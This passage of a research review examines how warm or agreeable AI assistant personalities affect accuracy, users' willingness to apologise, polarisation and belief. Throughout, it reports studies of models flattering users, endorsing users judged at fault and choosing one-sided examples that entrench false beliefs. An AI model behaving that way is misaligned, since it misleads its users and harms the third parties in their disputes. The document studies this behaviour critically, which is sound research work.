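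Tests with invented characters had similarly mixed results. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that agreeable characters made some models more sycophantic but had no effect, or the opposite effect, on others. It recommends adding a line such as "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy". A developer could add such a line to every friendly preset, and users who wanted only a friendly tone would still get that tone.

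### Separating the traits inside a model

Some researchers look for warmth and agreement in a model's internal activity. They compare the activity behind, for example, sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, and then *steer* the model by strengthening or weakening that difference while it runs. If two traits are separate, steering one should not change the other.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found this kind of separation between sycophantic agreement, justified agreement and excessive praise. This is encouraging for efforts to remove sycophantic agreement while keeping justified agreement, but the experiment didn't include warmth.

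*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of steering warmth and sycophancy in Llama 2 7B, a small and old model. Steering the model towards warmth raised its warmth score from 61.5 to 66 and left its sycophancy score almost unchanged, at about 85. Steering it away from sycophancy cut the sycophancy score to 46, but also cut warmth to 26.5. When the researchers steered both traits with a method designed to separate them, warmth recovered only to 43.

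In this model, adding warmth did not increase false agreement, but removing false agreement took away much of the warmth. If larger models behave the same way, a rule against sycophancy could leave a lonely user with less comfort, even if the rule didn't mention tone. It is far from certain that they do. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) looked for a single internal pattern behind giving in to a user's objections and found none that worked for steering, so results of this kind may not carry over from one model or behaviour to another.

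### What happens when the model knows its user

Memory also lets an assistant adapt to a user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on five datasets, with and without a short profile of an invented user. The profile included details such as age, education and personality, and the models got no instructions for using it. Another model then compared the two replies to each question. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the reply written with a profile scored higher, so 50 per cent means the profile made no difference.

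| | Emotional validation | Hedging | Accepting the user's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% |
| Moral disputes | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% |

With a profile, the models were more comforting and less blunt in both settings, but in personal advice they were much more likely to challenge how the user had described the problem. The moral disputes matter most for third parties, because they came from a Reddit forum where other users had already decided that the person asking was at fault. In these disputes, the profile made no consistent difference to whether the models blamed the user or the other person (50.3 per cent). However, these results only compare replies with and without a profile, and the replies without one may already have been too lenient.

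Debates showed the opposite result. When a user agreed or disagreed with a model's argument, the reply written with a profile was more open to the user's view in 70.4 per cent of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates with one model. Giving the model its opponent's profile did not make it change sides significantly more often, but it changed sides more often when the opponent argued from invented personal experience. Profiles did not systematically increase sycophancy on factual questions, which served as a check.

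Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role. In their account, a model acting as an adviser can use information about the user to diagnose the problem, while one acting as a peer uses it to get along with the user. This is plausible, but they inferred the roles from the datasets and didn't test the same question in both roles. Advice and debate also differ in other ways. For example, a model in a debate has already argued for a position that it could then abandon. They also varied the information the model had about the user, not how friendly the user had asked it to be, so their results are better evidence about memory than about a warmth setting.

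### Telling agreement from enthusiasm

A rule that restricts agreement but not tone needs a way to measure them separately. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups: *uncritical agreement* (supporting the user's view and not questioning it), *obsequiousness* (flattery and eagerness to please), and *excitement* (enthusiasm for the conversation).

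One study compared chatbots instructed to flatter and agree with the user with others instructed to challenge the user. On a five-point scale, the flattering chatbots scored 4.46 for uncritical agreement and 3.82 for obsequiousness, while the challenging ones scored 2.70 and 2.17. Their excitement scores were much closer, at 3.93 and 3.51. A chatbot can evidently seem enthusiastic while disagreeing with someone. Readers also trusted excited chatbots more and obsequious ones less, so a developer could reduce flattery without making an assistant less appealing.

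Chatbots that seemed more empathetic also tended to score higher for uncritical agreement, so the scale doesn't fully separate the two. It also can't measure whether the user was right. A chatbot that supports a tenant whose landlord unlawfully kept the deposit would score high on "uncritical" agreement, so training a model to score low might make it argue with people who are right.

Automating the scale creates another problem. Rehani and colleagues had three AI models rate the conversations, and all three easily distinguished the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones. But their ratings of excitement differed far more between the two groups than people's did. GPT-4 rated excitement at 4.92 for the flattering chatbots and 2.76 for the challenging ones, about five times the gap in people's ratings. A developer who relied on such ratings might restrict cheerfulness when the problem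 was agreement.

### The presets people actually use

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether ChatGPT's presets or trait controls change its accuracy or how readily it agrees. OpenAI says that changing the personality affects neither what ChatGPT can do nor the safety rules it follows, but its help page gives no test results. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a reviewer who spent a weekend with the controls found that they changed the tone instantly, though this doesn't show whether the answers stayed correct.

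In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality friendlier, adding touches like "Good question", and announced that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* complained that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising what users type differs from sycophancy. An assistant that says "Good question" to everyone isn't checking whether the question deserves it. Tests of whether a model agrees with users can easily miss this kind of praise, because a model can overrate someone's work without adopting their opinions. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise is about the quality of what users have produced.

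OpenAI missed sycophancy in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* says that some expert testers were worried about the model's tone before the update, but that the company's hands-on testing didn't explicitly look for sycophancy. OpenAI could test the presets fairly easily by asking ChatGPT the same questions under Friendly, Efficient and the default, with and without the user stating a false belief. It could then publish the error rates.

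Researchers have studied written instructions slightly more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* used them to give GPT-5.4-mini four personalities, from an objective one to one that put agreement ahead of accuracy. These instructions resemble what a user might write in ChatGPT's instruction box, but they directly vary how much the model favors agreement, so the results don't show how a request for warmth alone would affect accuracy.

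### From wrong answers to harmed people

All these tests score what a model writes. Suppose a landlord tells a warm assistant that he has had a miserable week and that his tenant surely owes him for a worn carpet. If the assistant wrongly agrees, the test counts one error, but it doesn't measure whether he believed the reply, whether he would have kept the tenant's deposit anyway, or whether the tenant got the money back. Error rates also don't measure how often people send such messages. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overstate the risk if users rarely combine personal troubles with factual questions.

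Kelley and Riedl warn that users may mistake a sympathetic, hedged answer for agreement, even when a careful reader would see that it disagrees. A model could then pass every test of accuracy and still leave the landlord sure that he was right. Warmth might not matter much, since Cheng and colleagues found that a friendlier style did not alter the effect of sycophancy on people. It might even help, because a landlord who would ignore a curt correction may listen to a kind one, though both replies would score the same on a test of accuracy.

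## Experiments on how agreeable assistants affect users' relationships

Researchers have to give users assistants that behave differently and compare what they do next to find out how an assistant's personality affects the way users treat others. Most of these experiments concern quarrels and other personal problems, so they nearly always involve a friend, relative or flatmate who could end up worse off.

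### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They tested the models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, from March to August 2025.

The researchers used three collections of text. The first had 3,027 requests for advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. The second had 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The third had 6,560 statements about possibly harmful acts, such as lying about when documents were sent or pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

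According to the article's headline figure, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the article measures each model's distance from the human rate. People endorsed the user's action in 39 per cent of the requests for advice, and the models' average rate was 48 points higher. The models also sided with 51 per cent of the posters whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47 per cent of the possibly harmful acts.

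These figures are a little less dramatic than they sound. Those for the advice requests cover only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which for a typical model was 885 of the 3,027. For the Reddit posts, Cheng and colleagues had the models give only a verdict for or against the poster, so a model that guessed at random would have sided with about half the posters. To tell leniency from bad judgement, we would also need to know how often the models blamed posters whom Reddit had cleared.

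### Three experiments on willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect of this agreement on 2,405 people. In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes where Reddit had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either took the poster's side or said the poster was wrong. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real dispute of their own and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

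Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three ratings into one measure of willingness to repair the conflict. The table compares participants who got an agreeing reply with those who got a disagreeing one.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
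|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | up 62% | down 28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | up 43% | down 21% |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | up 25% | down 10% |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, where users' willingness to repair the relationship fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. That is still a noticeable change after one conversation. The agreeable model in the live chats was also typical, endorsing users about as often as leading commercial assistants did at the time.

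One possible cause is that the agreeable model's replies contained little about the other person in the dispute. Cheng and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten of its replies mentioned that person's point of view, a much smaller share than for the disagreeing model.

The first experiment also tested warmth by having GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the tone of a close friend, with phrases like "I'm here for you", while keeping the content the same. The friendly tone didn't significantly change how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict, whether or not the reply agreed with them. This is the most direct evidence so far that a limit on warmth alone wouldn't protect the other person in a dispute. It isn't conclusive, because participants read one message about somebody else's dispute, and a friendly assistant that someone talks to every evening might have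 more influence.

Participants rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the model more, and in two of the experiments said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. Some called the model "objective" or "fair". Users' ratings had already pushed GPT-4o towards flattery, and such ratings don't include the views of the person who misses out on an apology.

Warning users about the flattery doesn't seem to do much for the other person in the conflict. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, repeated the live chats with 2,610 people, all of whom talked to an agreeable model. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but didn't make them more willing to repair their conflicts. A longer banner that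 mentioned damage to relationships did no better. No group talked to a less agreeable model, so the experiment can't show how large an effect the warnings could have removed.

Still, the result suggests that disclosure may not protect third parties. A user who knowingly picks a preset called "Always on your side" has consented to the flattery. But if the result holds for settings that people choose themselves, that user is no more likely to apologize to a flatmate than someone who didn't realize the assistant was flattering them.

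### What the other person loses

These experiments are the closest anyone has come to measuring how agreeable assistants affect people other than their users. Suppose the user who fell out with a flatmate over milk would have apologised, but the assistant persuades them that they have nothing to apologise for. The flatmate then gets no apology and may lose a friend.

In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a letter to the other person. Cheng and colleagues found that 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a reply that disagreed with them, but only 50 per cent did so after one that agreed. If real users behaved the same way, agreeing replies would mean that one in four of the people they were in dispute with did not get an apology or admission of fault they would otherwise have received.

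But those letters were addressed to imaginary people. In the live chats, where the disputes were real, the researchers measured only what participants intended, not whether they later apologised, and never contacted the other party. People who say they should apologise don't always do it, and some of those they had offended may not have wanted to hear from them.

It's also unclear how many of the participants in the live chats owed anyone an apology. Reddit users had judged the posters in the imagined disputes to be at fault, but the researchers deliberately asked live-chat participants about ambiguous situations, and nobody established who was to blame. Suppose a woman left her cousin off a guest list because he had insulted her husband. The disagreeing model would have told her that she was wrong. If she then decided to apologise, the researchers would have counted this as willingness to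 repair the relationship, though the cousin arguably owed her an apology.

The law rarely requires people to apologize, even when they owe someone an apology, so not receiving one is seldom a harm in Feinberg's sense. These results therefore support changing a default much more strongly than they support a legal ban, though the loss of many apologies could also weaken the shared habit of apologizing.

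### What users would have done otherwise

The effect of an assistant depends on what people would have done without it. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the researcher Ben Tappin points out that Cheng and colleagues compared the 11 models with strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. In the live chats, they compared an agreeable model with one told to condemn the user. Most people with a quarrel are more likely to ring a friend than to consult any of these, and the friend may flatter them just as much. Tappin argues that a chatbot can look harmful or beneficial depending on the comparison, just as a drug can look effective when compared with a placebo but useless when compared with an existing treatment.

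Some evidence supports his guess about friends. Most of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) said that friends and family often back them unconditionally. One had turned to AI for an outside view because her female friends nearly always decide that "the guy's just not good". *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, a review of psychological research, also reports evidence that people judge a close friend's wrongdoing more leniently than a stranger's.

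Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared ChatGPT with people in live conversation instead of on Reddit, because they thought Reddit's argumentative habits had made people look less agreeable than they are. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. ChatGPT affirmed the participant's plans in 87 per cent of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47 per cent. ChatGPT was still much more agreeable than a stranger, though the strangers hardly ever challenged anybody outright. Nobody has yet compared an assistant with users' own friends in this way.

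Unlike the experiments on apologies, this one measured a decision with real money at stake. People who had talked to ChatGPT gave £25.80 to charity on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant, which is a fairly weak reason to doubt that agreement makes people act less generously. Each group had fewer than 150 people, and even the 15 per cent gap between ChatGPT and no advice was not significant, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the live chats. Giving to charity is also quite different from admitting a fault to somebody you know.

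Tappin accepts that the *Science* experiments were well designed to measure the difference between a more and a less sycophantic assistant. That difference is most of what we want to know about personality settings, because if OpenAI removed a very agreeable preset, its users would presumably switch to another ChatGPT preset, and few would start calling their friends instead. His objection applies much more strongly to the broader claim that chatbots make people worse at settling quarrels than they would be without them.

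Comparing an agreeable assistant with one that condemns everybody is less useful for judging personality settings, because no company sells a condemning assistant. The alternative to an agreeable preset is an ordinary or candid one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison, a neutral assistant that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Among 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable assistant did not lead them to blame the other person in a conflict more, or to consider that person's perspective less.

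The two sets of results are compatible because blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise. But the comparison suggests that part of the effect in the live chats came from the disagreeing model making people more apologetic, rather than the agreeable one making them less so. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. If that is generally true, switching users from an agreeable assistant to a neutral one might not get the flatmate many more apologies. For that, the assistant might have to ask users how the quarrel looked to the flatmate.

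### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial to test whether the effects of agreement build up. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Over three weeks, people with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. All three assistants followed the same instructions on tone, so the trial tested the effect of agreement rather than warmth.

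People with the agreeable assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They didn't spend less time with others, and they felt about as well understood by them. But people with the neutral assistant felt better understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, while with the agreeable assistant this gap was only 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues think that friends start to seem like hard work when an assistant understands people without any effort on their part.

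The trial doesn't show whether the friends lost anything, because the researchers didn't ask them. Someone who enjoys an evening out slightly less but still turns up may be just as good company. The difference in satisfaction was also small, and the researchers had planned it as an exploratory measure, so someone should repeat the trial before anyone bases a rule on it.

In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the agreeable assistant expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their problem. They were also more inclined to feel that they had talked about it enough. They might therefore not call a friend, which would save the friend time but might also mean that they never hear the other side of the quarrel, since an assistant usually gets only the user's account. One participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*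 (2026), a study of young American adults, said that ChatGPT's agreement made him more confident before he confronted someone. He would then suggest that the two of them ask the chatbot together.

When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three assistants, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best, and were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This suggests that if a candid preset were added to the menu, many users would still choose the agreeable one, which would not help their flatmates. But the test was short, and preferring agreement to challenge doesn't mean that users want more flattery than assistants already provide.

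### Attachment, memory and advice from friends

An assistant could also affect other people by replacing them in a user's life. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied this in two trials with 3,534 people in the UK. In the main trial, 2,028 of them talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers steered the model to be more or less *relationship-seeking*, which meant joking, simulating emotions, telling users about itself and showing an interest in getting to know them. These behaviours go well beyond a friendly tone, but this trial is the closest thing to a long trial of a warmth setting.

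Relationship-seeking models made users more attached. On a 100-point scale, users were 6 points sadder when conversations ended than with models steered away from seeking relationships, and their desire for future AI companionship was higher by nearly as much. Users also saw the relationship-seeking models as more like a friend and less like a tool, by 14 points. Kirk and colleagues note that major developers now offer a similar choice between warm and businesslike versions in their personality menus.

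These effects peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, and the most intense version put people off. A rule that removed only the most intense version might therefore leave the most influential one available. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the moderate level by default.

After a month, though, the researchers found no discernible effect on users' emotional or social health, the latter a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness. If users had been dropping their friends, their answers about connectedness would probably have shown some of it. So the trial gives little support for limiting assistants' warmth to protect other people. Attachment might displace friends too slowly for a month-long trial to detect, but the attachment itself is the user's own concern.

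An assistant's memory, as well as its manner, could affect users. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in. In all three groups, people felt closer to the model and found it more useful as the days passed, and personalisation did not significantly change either trend.

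By the end of the experiment, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. According to Akbulut and colleagues, comfort with asking people had fallen in the unpersonalised group and in the group with memory, but comfort with asking friends and experts had held steady in the questionnaire group. They suggest that a model with a file of facts about its user is obviously a machine, while a model that remembers earlier conversations seems more like a friend and so replaces friends more easily. This is possible, but the evidence is thin, because the questionnaire group was significantly more comfortable than the unpersonalised group only with asking experts. The difference for friends fell just short of significance.

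The trial had no group that went without AI, so it can't show that talking to a model caused the fall. Thinking about their relationships for five days might make anyone warier of asking friends for help. The trial also didn't vary how warm or agreeable the model was. If regular use of any assistant makes people consult their friends less, restricting one personality setting would do little to prevent that.

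### A trial that includes the other person

To measure a spillover directly, researchers would have to enrol the user's partner or friend as well. This is evidently feasible, since *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), a trial of chatbots that help couples confide in each other, recruited 72 people as couples and randomly assigned each couple to one of three versions. A trial of personality settings would instead give the assistant to only one partner and, ideally, keep the other from knowing which version it was.

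The versions should include a very agreeable assistant, the ordinary default and a candid one, and another group should use no assistant. Asking that group whom they talked to instead would help answer Tappin. Another version could be warm but not agreeable, to test whether warmth affects the partner over several months.

The partner who doesn't use the assistant would then report what happened after each quarrel: whether they received an apology, whether it settled anything, and whether the user became more insulting or threatening. The researchers would also want to record legally relevant losses, such as money or a place to live, separately from hurt feelings.

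Counting apologies wouldn't be enough, because someone with a bullying partner may apologise far too often, and an assistant that takes their side could do them a lot of good. To separate the apologies that users owed from the ones they were right to withhold, the researchers would need both partners' accounts of a quarrel, and independent readers to judge who was at fault without knowing which assistant was involved.

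By the usual sample-size formula, such a trial would need about 400 couples in each group to detect an effect as large as the one on social satisfaction in the three-week trial. The effect on a partner who never used the assistant would probably be smaller. If it were half as large, each group would need about 1,600 couples.

Couples who volunteer for a study together probably get on better than most, and a person is unlikely to join a study with a neighbour who has just cut down their hedge. For disputes like that, researchers could ask users to share the messages they sent afterwards, with the other person's details removed. The messages would at least show whether the user apologised to the neighbour or insulted them again.

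## Experiments on beliefs, polarisation and misinformation

Researchers could in principle find and question the other party to a quarrel, but in the bus-lane debate the harm falls on a whole town. After talking to their assistants, residents who began on opposite sides might move further apart (*polarisation*), or more of them might come to believe something false. Researchers have tested both possibilities on people, though mostly with assistants that the participants didn't choose.

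### Thirty decisions with and without an assistant

The broadest of these experiments found the opposite of what most experts expected. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each, drawn at random from a set of 30. The tasks included deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger, splitting money between a savings account and a share fund, estimating a tax bill, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation. Most tasks had real money at stake. Other researchers had put the set together for a different purpose, so Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't pick tasks to suit a particular result.

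In each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a substantial amount or little or nothing. They then either decided straight away or talked it over for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The baseline chatbot had instructions to be friendly and concise. A more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Anyone could type that line into ChatGPT's instruction box, so it is unusually close to a personality setting.

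The baseline chatbot was sycophantic even without the extra line. In all 30 tasks, it agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticised. Of the considerations it offered, 62 per cent supported the participant's leaning, and the extra line raised that share to 77 per cent.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned one way and those who leaned the other. They expressed this gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's choices vary, so that they could combine choices measured in dollars, hours and tax bills.

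| | Gap between the two groups | Change from no chat |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 1.03 | |
| Baseline chatbot | 0.81 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 | −0.03 |

Talking to the baseline chatbot brought the two groups closer together, and both moved by about the same amount. Talking to the more sycophantic chatbot had almost none of this benefit, but it didn't leave the groups further apart than talking to nobody (the difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance).

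The implications for a personality setting depend on what it is compared with. If users who lost the agreeable setting went back to something like the baseline chatbot, their choices would become less polarised. But a user who chose the setting would leave other people no worse off than if he had never consulted an assistant, and that is hard to call harm under Mill's principle. A resident who chooses not to read the local newspaper also misses arguments that might have softened her view of the bus lane, but nobody thinks she has wronged the passengers.

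Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would increase polarisation. Only six expected the actual result, that the chatbot reduced polarisation, but less than it would have without the sycophancy.

The most likely explanation is that the chatbot told people things they hadn't thought of. One task asked how many dull counting jobs a participant would take on for 25 cents each. Someone who leans towards taking many has already thought about the money, so one remark about how tiring the work gets may sway them far more than three more sentences about money. Consistent with this, the baseline chatbot made people's answers 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner,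 study finds* (2026) reports a similar argument from the Financial Times' data editor, that AIs tend to move their users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. That is an improvement only when the consensus is right, but the gain in accuracy suggests that it often was in these tasks.

The more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their choices than the baseline did, but apparently improved their accuracy by less. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on polarisation better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it worst. This is further evidence that a rule about tone would miss the part of an assistant's behaviour that changes decisions.

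The baseline result was fairly consistent, with the gap narrowing in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was statistically significant (at the lenient 10 per cent level) in only ten of them. The gap widened significantly in only one task, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee, and that result barely met the 10 per cent threshold. Moral tasks were no different from the rest. But less polarisation doesn't necessarily mean that third parties do better. If a stingy participant sends a stranger more and a generous one sends less, the participants' choices have become more similar, but the strangers may have gained nothing overall.

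Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions tied to people's identity. Their tasks included hardly any such questions, and few people have strong feelings about the things they did include, such as coffee or counting jobs.

### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied exactly those questions in three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, the first experiment divided 1,083 Americans into four groups. Three groups discussed gun control, one with ordinary GPT-4o, one with a version that validated their views, and one with a version that questioned them. The fourth chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and moved on to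 abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that people who talked to the validating chatbot came away with opinions that were 2.68 percentage points more extreme, and were 4.04 points more certain. The questioning chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme. The researchers had predicted that ordinary GPT-4o would also make opinions more extreme, but it had no significant effect.

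In both papers, the ordinary assistant didn't drive people apart, but an instruction to agree pushed in that direction. The papers differ on whether an assistant with that instruction leaves people further apart than getting no advice.

The difference in topic probably explains much of this. People who care about gun control have heard the opposing arguments many times, so a chatbot can tell them little that might moderate their views, but few people have already thought about how many counting jobs to accept. The outcomes also differ, because participants lose no money by moving a slider from 80 to 83 on gun control, whereas in most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks a worse choice could cost them money. The difference in control groups matters less. Chatting about pets takes time and involves using a chatbot, unlike making a decision alone, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that extra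 thinking time explained their result.

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested which part of sycophancy was responsible for its effects. Some chatbots supplied facts on the user's side, and others only validated the user. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but the one-sided facts made opinions more extreme. Without facts, the validating and disagreeing chatbots had indistinguishable effects on extremity. So an assistant that calls its user wise does less to polarise people than one that offers no praise but lists five studies on the user's side and omits five on the other.

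A shift of 2.68 points is small, and it is in how strongly people hold an opinion they already had. A resident who already opposed the bus lane would vote against it either way. She might be less willing to compromise, which was the original concern, but nobody in these experiments had to negotiate with an opponent.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* comes closer to testing the choice between one setting and another. In one of its studies, 200 people discussed content moderation, the four-day week and single-use plastics with one of four versions of the same model. People's opinions moved away from neutral in 28 per cent of discussions with the ordinary version, 26 per cent with the most sycophantic version, and 19 per cent with the version that put accuracy first. The study was small, and the differences in how often people changed their opinions at all were not significant. But if the figures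 are roughly right, forbidding the sycophantic version would achieve little, because the ordinary version moved opinions away from neutral about as often. Making the accuracy-first version the default might achieve more. Participants became less confident in 13.9 per cent of discussions with that version, against 3.6 per cent with the ordinary one.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* also tested the four versions on 1,591 personal conflicts, each told once from each side. The most sycophantic version told both people that they were in the right in 63 per cent of the conflicts, compared with 25 per cent for the ordinary version and 19 per cent for the accuracy-first version. If two flatmates who have fallen out both use the most sycophantic version, there is a good chance that it will tell each of them that the other is to blame, though no one has yet tested this with two real flatmates.

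### How true examples can mislead

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how facts can do more damage than flattery, even to somebody who reasons perfectly.

Suppose each of 1,000 residents thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that bus lanes shorten journeys. If bus lanes do shorten journeys, 75 per cent of towns with one will report shorter journeys, compared with 25 per cent if they don't. Each resident asks an assistant for one example.

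An impartial assistant tells each resident about a town picked at random. If bus lanes work, 750 residents hear about a success and 250 hear about a failure. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, hearing about a success raises a resident's confidence from 60 to 82 per cent, and hearing about a failure lowers it to 33 per cent. The residents' average confidence rises to 70 per cent. If bus lanes don't work, only 250 residents hear about a success and the average falls to 45 per cent, so the average moves towards the truth in either case.

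A sycophantic assistant first finds out what its user thinks and then picks an example as if the user were right. Batista and Griffiths assume that people voice a belief about as often as they think it likely. If 1,000 residents each think it 60 per cent likely that bus lanes work, 600 will therefore say that they work and 400 that they don't. The assistant describes a success to 75 per cent of the first group (450 people) and 25 per cent of the second (100 people). Those 550 residents become 82 per cent confident that bus lanes work, while the other 450 fall to 33 per cent, so the average remains exactly 60 per cent.

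The residents' average would be 60 whether or not bus lanes work, because the facts about bus lanes had no influence on which examples people heard. Batista and Griffiths prove this for any number of competing beliefs. The examples arrive in just the proportions that the user's own beliefs predict, so on average they leave her beliefs unchanged. But the residents, who all started at 60, have split into two camps. Anyone who keeps repeating the same opinion will keep hearing examples that fit it, and will grow steadily surer because she makes the single mistake of treating them as a fair sample.

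To test this on people, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 participants a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be right, and between rounds GPT-5.1 gave them new examples. Every example in the confirming, contradicting and random groups fit the true rule.

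| How the assistant chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

An assistant that confirms guesses might reassure someone who guessed "goes up by two" by showing them 8, 10, 12. A random set such as 14, 2, 30 would have shown at once that the guess was wrong. The ordinary assistant behaved much like the one that confirms guesses.

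A fifth group used an assistant that was told to validate people enthusiastically but was given no instructions about choosing examples. This group did no worse than the ordinary assistant's users, with 11.8 per cent finding the rule. Here too, enthusiasm seems to have been harmless compared with the choice of evidence.

The difference between confirming and contradicting examples was significant for confidence but not for finding the rule. People in the random group also dropped out more often, with about 16 per cent giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent in the confirming group. Those who left may have been the most confused, but the gap between random examples and the ordinary assistant is too large for dropout to explain all of it.

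Ordinary assistants helped people in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks but not in the number puzzle, probably because they could contribute little to the puzzle except examples. A chatbot can teach someone estimating a tax bill how tax bands work, even if it also tells him that his first guess was sensible. In the number puzzle, an assistant whose examples all fit the person's guess offers nothing else useful. Real questions lie between these two cases. "Are there towns where bus lanes failed?" is close to the number puzzle, because the resident who asks it wants examples.

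### Spiralling in simulated conversations

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated such conversations over 100 rounds. They use *delusional spiralling* to mean a user's growing confidence in a false belief over a long exchange with a chatbot.

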